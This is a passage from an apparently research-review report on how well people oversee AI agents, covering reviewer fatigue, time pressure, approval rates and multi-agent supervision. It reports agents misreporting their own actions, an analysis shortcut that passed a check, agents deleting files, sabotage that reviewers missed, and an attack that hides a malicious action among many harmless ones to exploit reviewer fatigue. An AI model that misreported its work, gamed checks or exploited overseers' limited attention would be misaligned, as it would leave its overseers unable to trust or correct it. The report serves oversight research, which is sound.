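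The complacency findings probably apply better to AI agents, because the cockpit participants also supervised a mostly reliable system while busy with other work. But the cockpit software missed at least one in every eight malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues expected that complacency could also be a problem with automation 99% reliable or better, but did not test this.

### Fatigue from checking AI-written code

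In the most relevant experiment on fatigue, *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people completed three Python tasks. Each participant worked without AI and with three kinds of coding assistant. One made suggestions in the code, one answered questions in a chat, and one asked for instructions in a structured form. All three used the same AI model, so differences between them came from the interface.

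With AI, participants finished faster, produced more correct code and had a lower workload, but their stress and fatigue rose from task to task. To find out why, the researchers built an index of verification load from several signs of effortful checking: failed attempts, the time before the code first ran, how much of the code people rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. The index statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue.

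This fits the idea that checking AI work is tiring, but it doesn't prove it. Failures, pauses and rewriting also occur when someone struggles with a difficult problem, so the index may partly measure difficulty. Most of the data came from a single session. More importantly for this report, Fan and colleagues did not measure whether tired participants missed more unwanted actions by an agent.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased programmers' measured workload when they had to understand existing code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. The quiz that followed, which they took without AI, also required more effort after AI-assisted reading. The proposed explanation is that participants had to both understand the code and compare the AI's account with their own. This result conflicts with that of Fan and colleagues, possibly because the tasks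 differed. An assistant that writes code removes work that remains when an assistant explains existing code.

### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention is limited, asking a person to approve every action might do more harm than asking them to approve only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. Software called a guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions go ahead without review, but the reviewer has more to do.

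The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a capacity C, then loses two percentage points of reliability with every further review until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. If the reviewer's capacity is 25, r is 100% up to the 25th review, falls to 50% by the 50th, and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

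Turan ran this model on 125 actions by a coding agent and looked for the safest threshold:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises and then falls as the guard sends more actions to the reviewer. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, about 44 of which the reviewer had seen. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there had been about 100 harmless actions.

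The fatigue in these results is assumed. Turan chose the formula for it without fitting it to data from people, and *Headroom*, Turan's demonstration of the system, states that this was not a human study. The finding that reviewing everything is worse follows largely from the formula.

The model's result also depends on the assumption that the reviewer never rests. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 took a break after every 25 actions and came back fresh, as Mackworth's participants did, reliability would never fall, and reviewing all 125 actions would be the safest policy. The model therefore gives designers more reason to find out how reviewers tire and recover than to send 64% of actions for review.

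The 125 actions and their risk scores are real data, though the set is deliberately difficult. One person, Turan, labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Three language models, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, then judged the same actions and agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. This figure doesn't estimate how much people agree, because the reviewers were models and some disagreement was built into their roles. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

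Yan's experiment, a small test with real people, showed no such reversal. Participants who answered 18 prompts blocked more overreach than those who answered about 11 under their own rules. This doesn't contradict the model, because 18 prompts may be within most people's capacity.

### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining attention. In Mackworth's test, a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. Much shorter breaks may also work. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. The interruptions took up about a tenth of the session. Martin and colleagues cite later evidence that even very short breaks can improve performance by briefly raising motivation.

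Telling people to pay attention is less promising. Participants in Mackworth's test did no better when warned to be on high alert at a particular time. They improved sharply after a phone call encouraging them to try harder, but the call also interrupted the task, which may itself have helped.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise fatigue. Rotation should give the same benefit as a break, because somebody else keeps watch in the meantime, but none of these studies tested it with agents. However, a reviewer who takes over at step 100 has not seen the first 99 steps, and so may miss violations that are recognisable only from those steps.

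Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. As noted earlier, agents' users may get none when they miss something.

Reducing the number of reviews would also help, and an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how many it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one system needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%.

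### Planted test items

Airport security software gives screeners both targets and feedback by inserting the image of a weapon into an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then telling the screener whether they caught it. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors for people who oversee agents. For instance, a system could occasionally ask permission for a payment that nobody requested and that it would never make.

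In a 1969 laboratory study, Baddeley and Colquhoun asked people to spot rows of disks in which one disk was slightly too large, and varied how often such rows appeared, from 2% to 36% of the time. People caught more of these rows when they were common, but also raised more false alarms. Planting faults for reviewers to find may therefore make them more willing to object without making them better at telling good actions from bad.

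The cockpit experiment suggests that the schedule of failures affects how well people notice them. Raising a constant failure rate did not help, but changing the rate every ten minutes did. By analogy, planting several faults in one session and none in the next might work better than planting one in every 50 steps, though nobody has tested this with agents.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how often a person catches faults during real work, even if they don't make anyone more alert. A useful estimate requires a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10, the plausible range for their detection rate is about 31% to 83%, and if they catch 30 of 50, it is still 46% to 72%. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. If every planted fault is an unrequested payment, reviewers may become very good at spotting those but still miss a wrong date.

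## Time pressure, interruptions and supervising several agents

Even a rested reviewer can miss an unwanted action if they don't have time to look for it. Suppose an agent prepares a quote for a client in 40 steps and uses last year's prices in one of them. A user who has two minutes before a meeting and spends 15 seconds on each step can open only eight. If they choose those eight at random, there is an 80% chance that they won't open the step with the old prices.

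People in a hurry usually rely on shortcuts to decide what to check. Some go straight to the riskiest step, such as a payment. Others read only the agent's final report, or accept the work as soon as something looks right. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time, but agents sometimes depart from their plans, and code that passes its tests can still have defects.

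Users hurry for different reasons. One may have a client who needs a quote by five o'clock, another may just want to finish and go home, and a third may have no deadline but be supervising three other agents. A later deadline would help the first user, but the second might not spend the extra time checking, and the third needs fewer agents or a better way to see which one needs attention.

### Experiments with a clock

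In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people solved puzzles by applying a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less suitable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve puzzles. Some of them saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. Nothing happened when the 60-second clock ran out, so everyone had the same amount of time.

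| When the AI gave its advice | Poor advice followed, without and with clocks | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 86 s, 44 s | 66%, 51% |
| Before the person answered | 41%, 59% | 76 s, 41 s | 77%, 74% |
| After the person's first answer | 36%, 44% | 79 s, 55 s | 79%, 76% |
| A random mix of these | 50%, 44% | 76 s, 54 s | 73%, 73% |

When the advice came first, the clocks made people follow 18 percentage points more of the poor recommendations (95% interval roughly 7 to 29). Accuracy fell by only three points because most of the advice was good. If an agent went wrong in one run out of 50, the same change in behaviour would lower the overall success rate by at most 0.4 points. A company that tracked only its success rate would hardly notice that its reviewers were missing more errors.

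The clocks did not have this effect in every group. People who got a random mix followed poor advice slightly less often with the clocks. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without clocks. The increase when advice came first was small and could have been due to chance (from 51% to 56%, p = 0.13). One reason may be that people kept up their pace after the clocks disappeared. Practice could also have made them faster.

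Less time can also make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, likewise cites a finding that people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they already have, which would explain both sets of results. With an agent, the answer they already have is usually the agent's, because they see finished work before forming their own view.

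Experts also relied more on AI under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They had a ten-second time limit on half of the images. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

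Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 AI-assisted estimates under each condition. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The AI's help seemed to offset some of the harm from hurrying. The countdown raised the average error over all images from 13.6 to 15.3 points when people worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI's estimate.

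### Who relies most on the AI

In the alien experiments, people who often followed poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well, with or without clocks. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people in advance. An employer choosing people to oversee agents might therefore learn more from a short trial with planted faults than from a questionnaire.

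In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed poor advice were 70% accurate on hard puzzles under time pressure when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 55% accurate when they saw the advice first. A user can't do an agent's whole task first, but could write down the expected date or a plausible price before opening the final report.

The pathology professionals with more years of experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. High confidence can therefore accompany either less or more reliance, depending on whether the person formed it before or after seeing the AI's answer.

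### Deadlines with coding tools

No published experiment seems to have given people a deadline and measured how many of an agent's unwanted actions they caught. The closest is *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which had 40 freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked, including coding agents. Half had one hour and half had four.

The researchers used a language model to estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of those steps that the AI saved. The average was 45% for people with one hour and 31% for people with four (p = 0.018). People with one hour reused the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for people with four hours. They also rejected the output less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%).

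This is good evidence that people with less time accept more outputs, but not that they miss more faults. The researchers did not plant faults or record which outputs were wrong, so some of the four-hour group's extra rejections may have been of good code. Planting the same faults in both groups' work would show whether people with less time miss more of them.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

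Robotics researchers have studied divided attention for longer. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long a person can leave it alone. The number of robots one person can control at once is called the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual estimate:

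fan-out = (time alone + time needed) ÷ time needed

If an agent can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is (9 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4. The user spends 3 minutes on each of the four agents in turn and returns to the first after 12 minutes, just as its 9 minutes of working alone end. With a fifth agent, each agent would wait 3 minutes in every round.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the user no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, three agents would keep the user busy 75% of the time, and two would take up 50%.

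The estimate also leaves out some delays. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide the time a robot needs into choosing which robot to attend to, regaining the context, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a robot spends waiting because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed that it needs help. These delays reduce the fan-out quickly:

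| Assumption | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes of attention, no delays | 9 ÷ 3 + 1 | 4 |
| 1 more minute to regain context | 9 ÷ 4 + 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 further minutes before the user notices | 9 ÷ 6 + 1 | 2.5 |
| Only 1 minute of attention, no delays | 9 ÷ 1 + 1 | 10 |

In a simulation of one person supervising four military drones, the predicted number of drones a person could supervise fell by up to 67% when the prediction included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of this waiting occurred because the operator had lost track of the situation. Even for highly automated drones that needed attention only in exceptional cases, the predicted number fell by 36%.

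Measured limits on how many robots one person can control vary with the task. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out (robots per operator) of 2.30 for simulated search-and-rescue robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes results by Olsen and Wood in which adding robots beyond about eight helped little. In a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, operators seemed more effective below their maximum capacity.

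The main problem with applying fan-out to oversight is that users appear able to supervise more agents when they check each one less. In the last row of the table, a user who cuts each check from three minutes to one appears able to supervise ten agents. The estimate also assumes that someone knows how long an agent can safely work alone. A stuck robot is easy to recognise, but an agent may book the wrong flight in its second minute and keep working. Fan-out is therefore a better estimate of how many agents a person can keep busy than of how many they can check properly.

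### Several coding agents at once

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Their maximums were generally between three and eight, although one developer described sending small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. These numbers are close to the robotics estimates, but they don't show that developers can supervise that many agents well. The developers often missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found much later that an agent had stopped to wait for an answer.

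The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, logs each agent's work and shows every agent's status on a dashboard. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on six small coding tasks for up to 20 minutes with the tool and another six without it.

| | Usual tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
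| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Participants got more done and felt better informed, but did not feel much more able to correct the agents. The researchers checked that the completed tasks matched real changes in the code, but participants did not have to review the code, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults they would have caught.

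The dashboard showed an agent's card in blue while the agent was running, yellow when it needed an answer and green when it reported that it had finished. If an agent had made a wrong assumption without reporting it, its card could be either blue or green. Better alerts of this kind help people notice that an agent has stopped, which is much easier than noticing that it has done something wrong. Long and colleagues cite a separate study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

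*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more activity than people can review, and warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. This seems plausible when coding agents run in parallel, because the number of finished tasks keeps rising while the share that people have checked falls.

### Returning after an interruption

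Someone who returns to an agent after 20 minutes has to recall what they asked for, find out what the agent has done since, and understand why it did it. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember or even find what they had asked for in another. In a survey before the experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 15 said they had difficulty reconstructing agents' decisions.

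Forgetting the details matters most when an action is wrong because of an earlier step or instruction. In the invoice example, a user who returns just as the agent asks to send the file may remember that the auditor is an approved recipient but forget the rule about summary totals, and so see nothing wrong with the request.

Seven of the 14 interviewed developers kept written logs so they could pick up where they had left off. One recovered the context by reading these logs and said they were not looking at the code. Reading a log is quick, but if an agent wrote it, it can contain the same omissions and false claims as a final report. ParallelPilot keeps the raw records behind its summaries, so a user can check them. Participants said that switching disrupted their focus less with the tool (2.69 out of 7, compared with 4.50). It is unknown whether they would also have caught more errors,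 and no experiment seems to have measured detection after an interruption.

Agents also perform worse when they switch between tasks. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), seven coding agents completed 11.5 percentage points fewer of the measured tasks when they switched between unfinished tasks in a single session than in uninterrupted sessions. A user who puts several jobs into one conversation may therefore face more faults while their own attention is divided. Giving each job its own session might avoid the drop in the agent's performance, but the user would still have to switch between jobs.

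### When a quick check is enough

Checking every agent's work thoroughly would waste time. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs contain a fault, a 30-second check catches 30% of these faults, and a five-minute check catches 60%. The longer check then catches one extra fault in about 167 runs, which takes an additional 12.5 hours of checking. That time is well spent if the fault is a deleted archive of family photos, but not if it is a badly chosen playlist.

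The alien experiment also supports relying on an AI when time is short. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first scored 74%, compared with 51% for people without AI and 70% for the AI's own recommendations. They did this well even though they followed more poor advice than people who weren't under time pressure.

The argument is weaker for work that is reversible only in principle. A user can restore a deleted file only if they notice it is gone and a copy still exists. Small losses also add up when an agent repeats them. An unrequested $12 insurance policy is trivial once, but costs $624 a year if the agent buys it every week. Users could prevent most of that cost by checking the first few runs carefully, and quick checks would make more sense afterwards.

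Users also need to recognise which runs deserve more attention, and may not respond well when they do. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes deferred to wrong AI advice more often, though this was only a trend. People who took longer to decide were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. More time therefore won't always improve judgement, especially if the user has no better evidence.

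## How people check agents in everyday use

In an experiment, researchers know which actions are bad and decide what participants see. In ordinary work, people who use agents decide how much to check, and usually nobody records what they missed. Evidence about everyday checking therefore comes from product records, accident reports and interviews, and from a few cases in which researchers reviewed real work to find out who had caught which errors.

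### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and links the prompts to approval fatigue. This figure doesn't show whether users read the requests or what share of bad ones they catch, because Anthropic doesn't report how many were bad.

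The four hypothetical users below each receive 1,000 requests and approve 930 of them:

| User | Bad requests received | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 12 | 58 | 60% |
| Jon | 20 | 1 | 69 | 5% |
| Kim | 70 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Lee | 200 | 70 | 0 | 35% |

Ines refuses good and bad requests at the same rates as the participants in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve each action. Those participants approved about 73% of all requests, because seven of the 18 actions were overreach. If 2% of requests are bad, the same behaviour produces an approval rate of 93%. Jon also approves 93% of requests, but he refuses the rest almost at random.

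The approval rate sets an upper limit on the share of bad requests users could have caught. If more than 7% of requests were bad, users must have approved some of them, and someone in Lee's position could have caught at most 35% of the bad ones. Real users probably catch fewer, because they also refuse harmless requests, for instance when they would rather do something another way.

The 93% also leaves out every action that Claude Code took without asking. It doesn't ask before reading a file, and users can switch off all prompts or set rules that always allow certain commands. Anthropic notes that many people had set up very broad rules for convenience, such as allowing any Python script to run. Such a rule may let a harmful script run even if the user refuses every bad request they see.

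Anthropic responded by letting software make most of these decisions. In auto mode, a second AI model judges any action that could do real damage. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. The user gets involved only after the second model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test included only overreach that people had noticed. The model may do worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

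When the model missed something, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise turn prompts off, and says it is arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The approval rate doesn't show how many users are in each group.

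### Reports of damaged files

Accident reports can describe real harm, which approval records don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports from software projects' issue pages, forums, social media, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness not shown to have caused harm.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these reports, mostly through automatic approval and sometimes through uninformative prompts. A report can have several causes. The AI model contributed to 168 reports, and the software around it, such as its filters and permission settings, contributed to 218.

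Automatic approval contributed to about 28% of the reports, but these counts can't show whether it is riskier, because few people report sessions that went well. If people also use automatic approval in 28% of all sessions, those sessions are no more likely than others to end in a report.

One case shows how a reasonable decision can cause harm later. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The user meant to allow only that clean-up, but the protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

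In the reports where the researchers could tell whether and when the affected user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger than 8%, because people who never notice a problem can't report it. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers, and most involved the silent theft of passwords or similar credentials.

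Even users who noticed an unwanted action immediately were sometimes too late to avoid losing data. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 23% described a total loss of data and 17% a partial loss. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent continued without acknowledging what it had done.

### What users remember and post about

Posts about agents are also biased towards failures that somebody noticed. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues classified, 679 of the 6,623 incidents (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The 10.3% is a share of reported incidents, not of all agent actions.

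Asking people directly about agent failures doesn't reveal all of them. Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 gave a specific example that fitted the researchers' definition. Together, the answers covered 14 of the 23 types of failure. When the researchers showed participants written scenarios, at least one person recognised each type from their own experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

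How often people posted about a type of failure was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it (rank correlation of 0.03), so the posts are a poor guide to which failures are most common.

Scenarios can help people recall failures they have forgotten, but not ones they never noticed. Only one of 14 participants said an agent had exposed their information. Such exposure may be rare, or people may not notice it. Participants more often reported experiencing the types of failure they rated as easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46), as we would expect if some failures went unnoticed.

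### What practitioners say they check

*Let the Agent Do It?* gives a broader picture of everyday habits. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
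| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

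These answers probably make people look more careful than they are. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites an eye-tracking study in which the way code reviewers worked differed from how they said they would review.

Most respondents described checking selectively, with more attention to actions that could do damage or that they hadn't expected. This pattern is more informative than the exact percentages. Selective checking makes sense if dangerous requests are easy to recognise, but it works less well in the earlier invoice example, where the request to send a file to an approved auditor looks routine.

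Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found less live supervision than the survey did. Most never made a point of following the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it did so briefly. The difference may come partly from the wording, because someone can stop an agent when necessary without watching it continuously. The samples also differed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

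The developers tended to divide their work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly, so they could review each result rather than watch the agent work. They also looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Checking for long runs may catch an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it would miss one that quickly does the wrong thing.

Developers relied on the agent's plan, test results and spot checks to shorten the final review. One developer looked through the names and inputs of all the new functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This could expose work that nobody requested, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake inside a function that belonged there.

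Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But two agents may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way and agree on an answer the user didn't want.

Some developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate. Even a careful review like this may catch few errors, because the reader doesn't know what a mistake in that language looks like.

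How much developers checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another let the agent run freely when building a prototype for a demonstration.

Correcting a fault can take a lot of work. One developer found that redirecting an agent rarely worked, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Others had to review all the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. This gives people a reason to accept small faults, and an observer could wrongly conclude that they hadn't noticed them.

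### A wrong method with the right answer

Interviews can't reveal an error that the developer never found. Passi and Singh could see such errors more easily because they observed a computational biology laboratory testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

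The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close enough to the group average to put the answer within the permitted margin, so the agent passed. For instance, if three flies moved at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, using only the middle one would give the correct average of 10. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent reached its answer.

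The same laboratory could quickly catch some errors without reading a full trace. For a task about walking, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something is wrong with the data or the analysis.

That plot wouldn't reveal every mistake. Some programming languages count video frames from 0 and others from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the plot will still look plausible. The researcher has to think of checking the numbering to find this error.

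These cases don't provide a detection rate, and they probably show more careful checking than most agents receive. The team was evaluating agents, so its job included finding out how they had reached an answer. A researcher who only wanted the flies' average speed might have accepted the answer based on a single fly.

### Tracing who caught each error

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring who notices errors in real work. It describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, in which one scientist directed a team of agents at a research facility. A lead agent passed tasks to four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced reports and plots.

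Afterwards, an AI model read all the messages and looked for corrections, where someone showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. It then traced who had introduced each error, who had first caught it and who had reported the fix. A link counted only if at least two of the model's three separate checks agreed.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that somebody caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
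| Caught first by the scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Caught first by the lead agent | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| Caught first by a specialist agent | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Specialist agents' errors caught by the scientist | 12% | 12% | 26% |

The last row covers only errors that the specialist agents introduced. Its figures work out to about 3 of 24, 8 of 64 and 15 of 57. The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of all the errors and caught many of them itself.

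The scientist's percentages in the audit are shares of the caught errors that the scientist caught first, not detection rates. They can overstate how well the scientist noticed errors, because the record omits errors that nobody caught. If another 57 specialist errors had gone unnoticed in the third session, the scientist's share would have been 13% rather than 26%. They can also understate it. When an agent corrected its own mistake within a minute, the scientist had no chance to find it, so a low share doesn't prove that the scientist was inattentive.

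The kinds of errors the scientist caught may matter more than the number. The scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart, and a specialist agent corrected the program. The scientist also noticed that the agents had drifted towards measuring the wrong kind of structure. Both errors were easier to see in the results than in the agents' messages.

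The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. When both make mistakes, having people and agents check each other may work better than relying on either alone, but Luthra and colleagues didn't compare the team of scientist and agents with any alternative.

The counts also depend on how the audit defined an error. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections fixed only a statement, such as a misreading of a result, and required no change to the code or settings. Human annotators rechecked samples of the traced chains, which covered decisions as well as corrections, and confirmed 62% to 86% of the chains they checked. The audit covered only one scientist and one set of agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how other people would do.

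### Lost attention or reasonable trust?

People often check agents only lightly in everyday use. Light checking and high approval rates may mean that people have stopped paying attention, or that they have learned which actions are safe and moved their effort to where it is most useful.

Some users describe paying less attention when they check agents. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" as the requests kept looking similar. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything the agent wrote. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information.

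Other habits seem to reflect reasonable trust. Of the respondents, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less as it proved reliable, and 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Dhanorkar and Passi defend developers' rules of thumb as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can review, but they don't settle which rules are worth keeping.

Encountering a failure seems to make users less concerned about it. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had encountered a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had not encountered it but found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to limit the damage. But the survey included only experienced users, most of whom used agents very frequently, so it probably missed people who had given up on agents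 after a serious failure.

People who reasonably trust an agent can also monitor it instead of approving each action. They might let it edit files freely, interrupt it if it goes off course, and inspect the changes before keeping them. They then get fewer prompts and have more context for each decision. This suits work that is easy to undo, but not sending emails or making payments.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes YoloFS, a system that holds back all changes to files until the user accepts them and asks for permission when the agent tries to open something sensitive. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents spotted and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. The user would still have a chance to prevent the damage in those three tasks, but the result does not show that they would recognise it.

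Monitoring an agent can replace approving its actions only if people actually monitor it. In the survey, 40.2% of respondents said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. They may review the result carefully later, but the published percentages don't show how many people neither monitor agents closely nor review the results carefully.

Trust based on experience can be misplaced because people learn only from the failures they notice. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 runs and its user notices four. The agent appears to be right 96% of the time, but is actually right 90% of the time. If the user then checks less and notices only two of the ten mistakes in the next 100 runs, the agent appears to have improved to 98%. The user's trust grows, which is sensible given what they saw, even though the agent hasn't improved.

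Better records could help distinguish between the two explanations. If users have learned what is safe, they should approve harmless requests quickly but still slow down for harmful ones and refuse most of them. If they have stopped paying attention, they should approve both kinds at nearly the same speed and rate. Someone other than the user would have to judge whether each request in a sample was harmful, including those the user approved without complaint.

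## Why laboratory detection rates may not hold in everyday use

In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw a consequence statement refused 76% of the violating requests. They had agreed to spend about 20 minutes judging requests, half of which were violations. An office worker who gets a few dozen requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, might catch a much smaller share, or a larger one if their own money is involved. There is little direct evidence either way. Dhanorkar and Passi point out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

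### The low-prevalence effect

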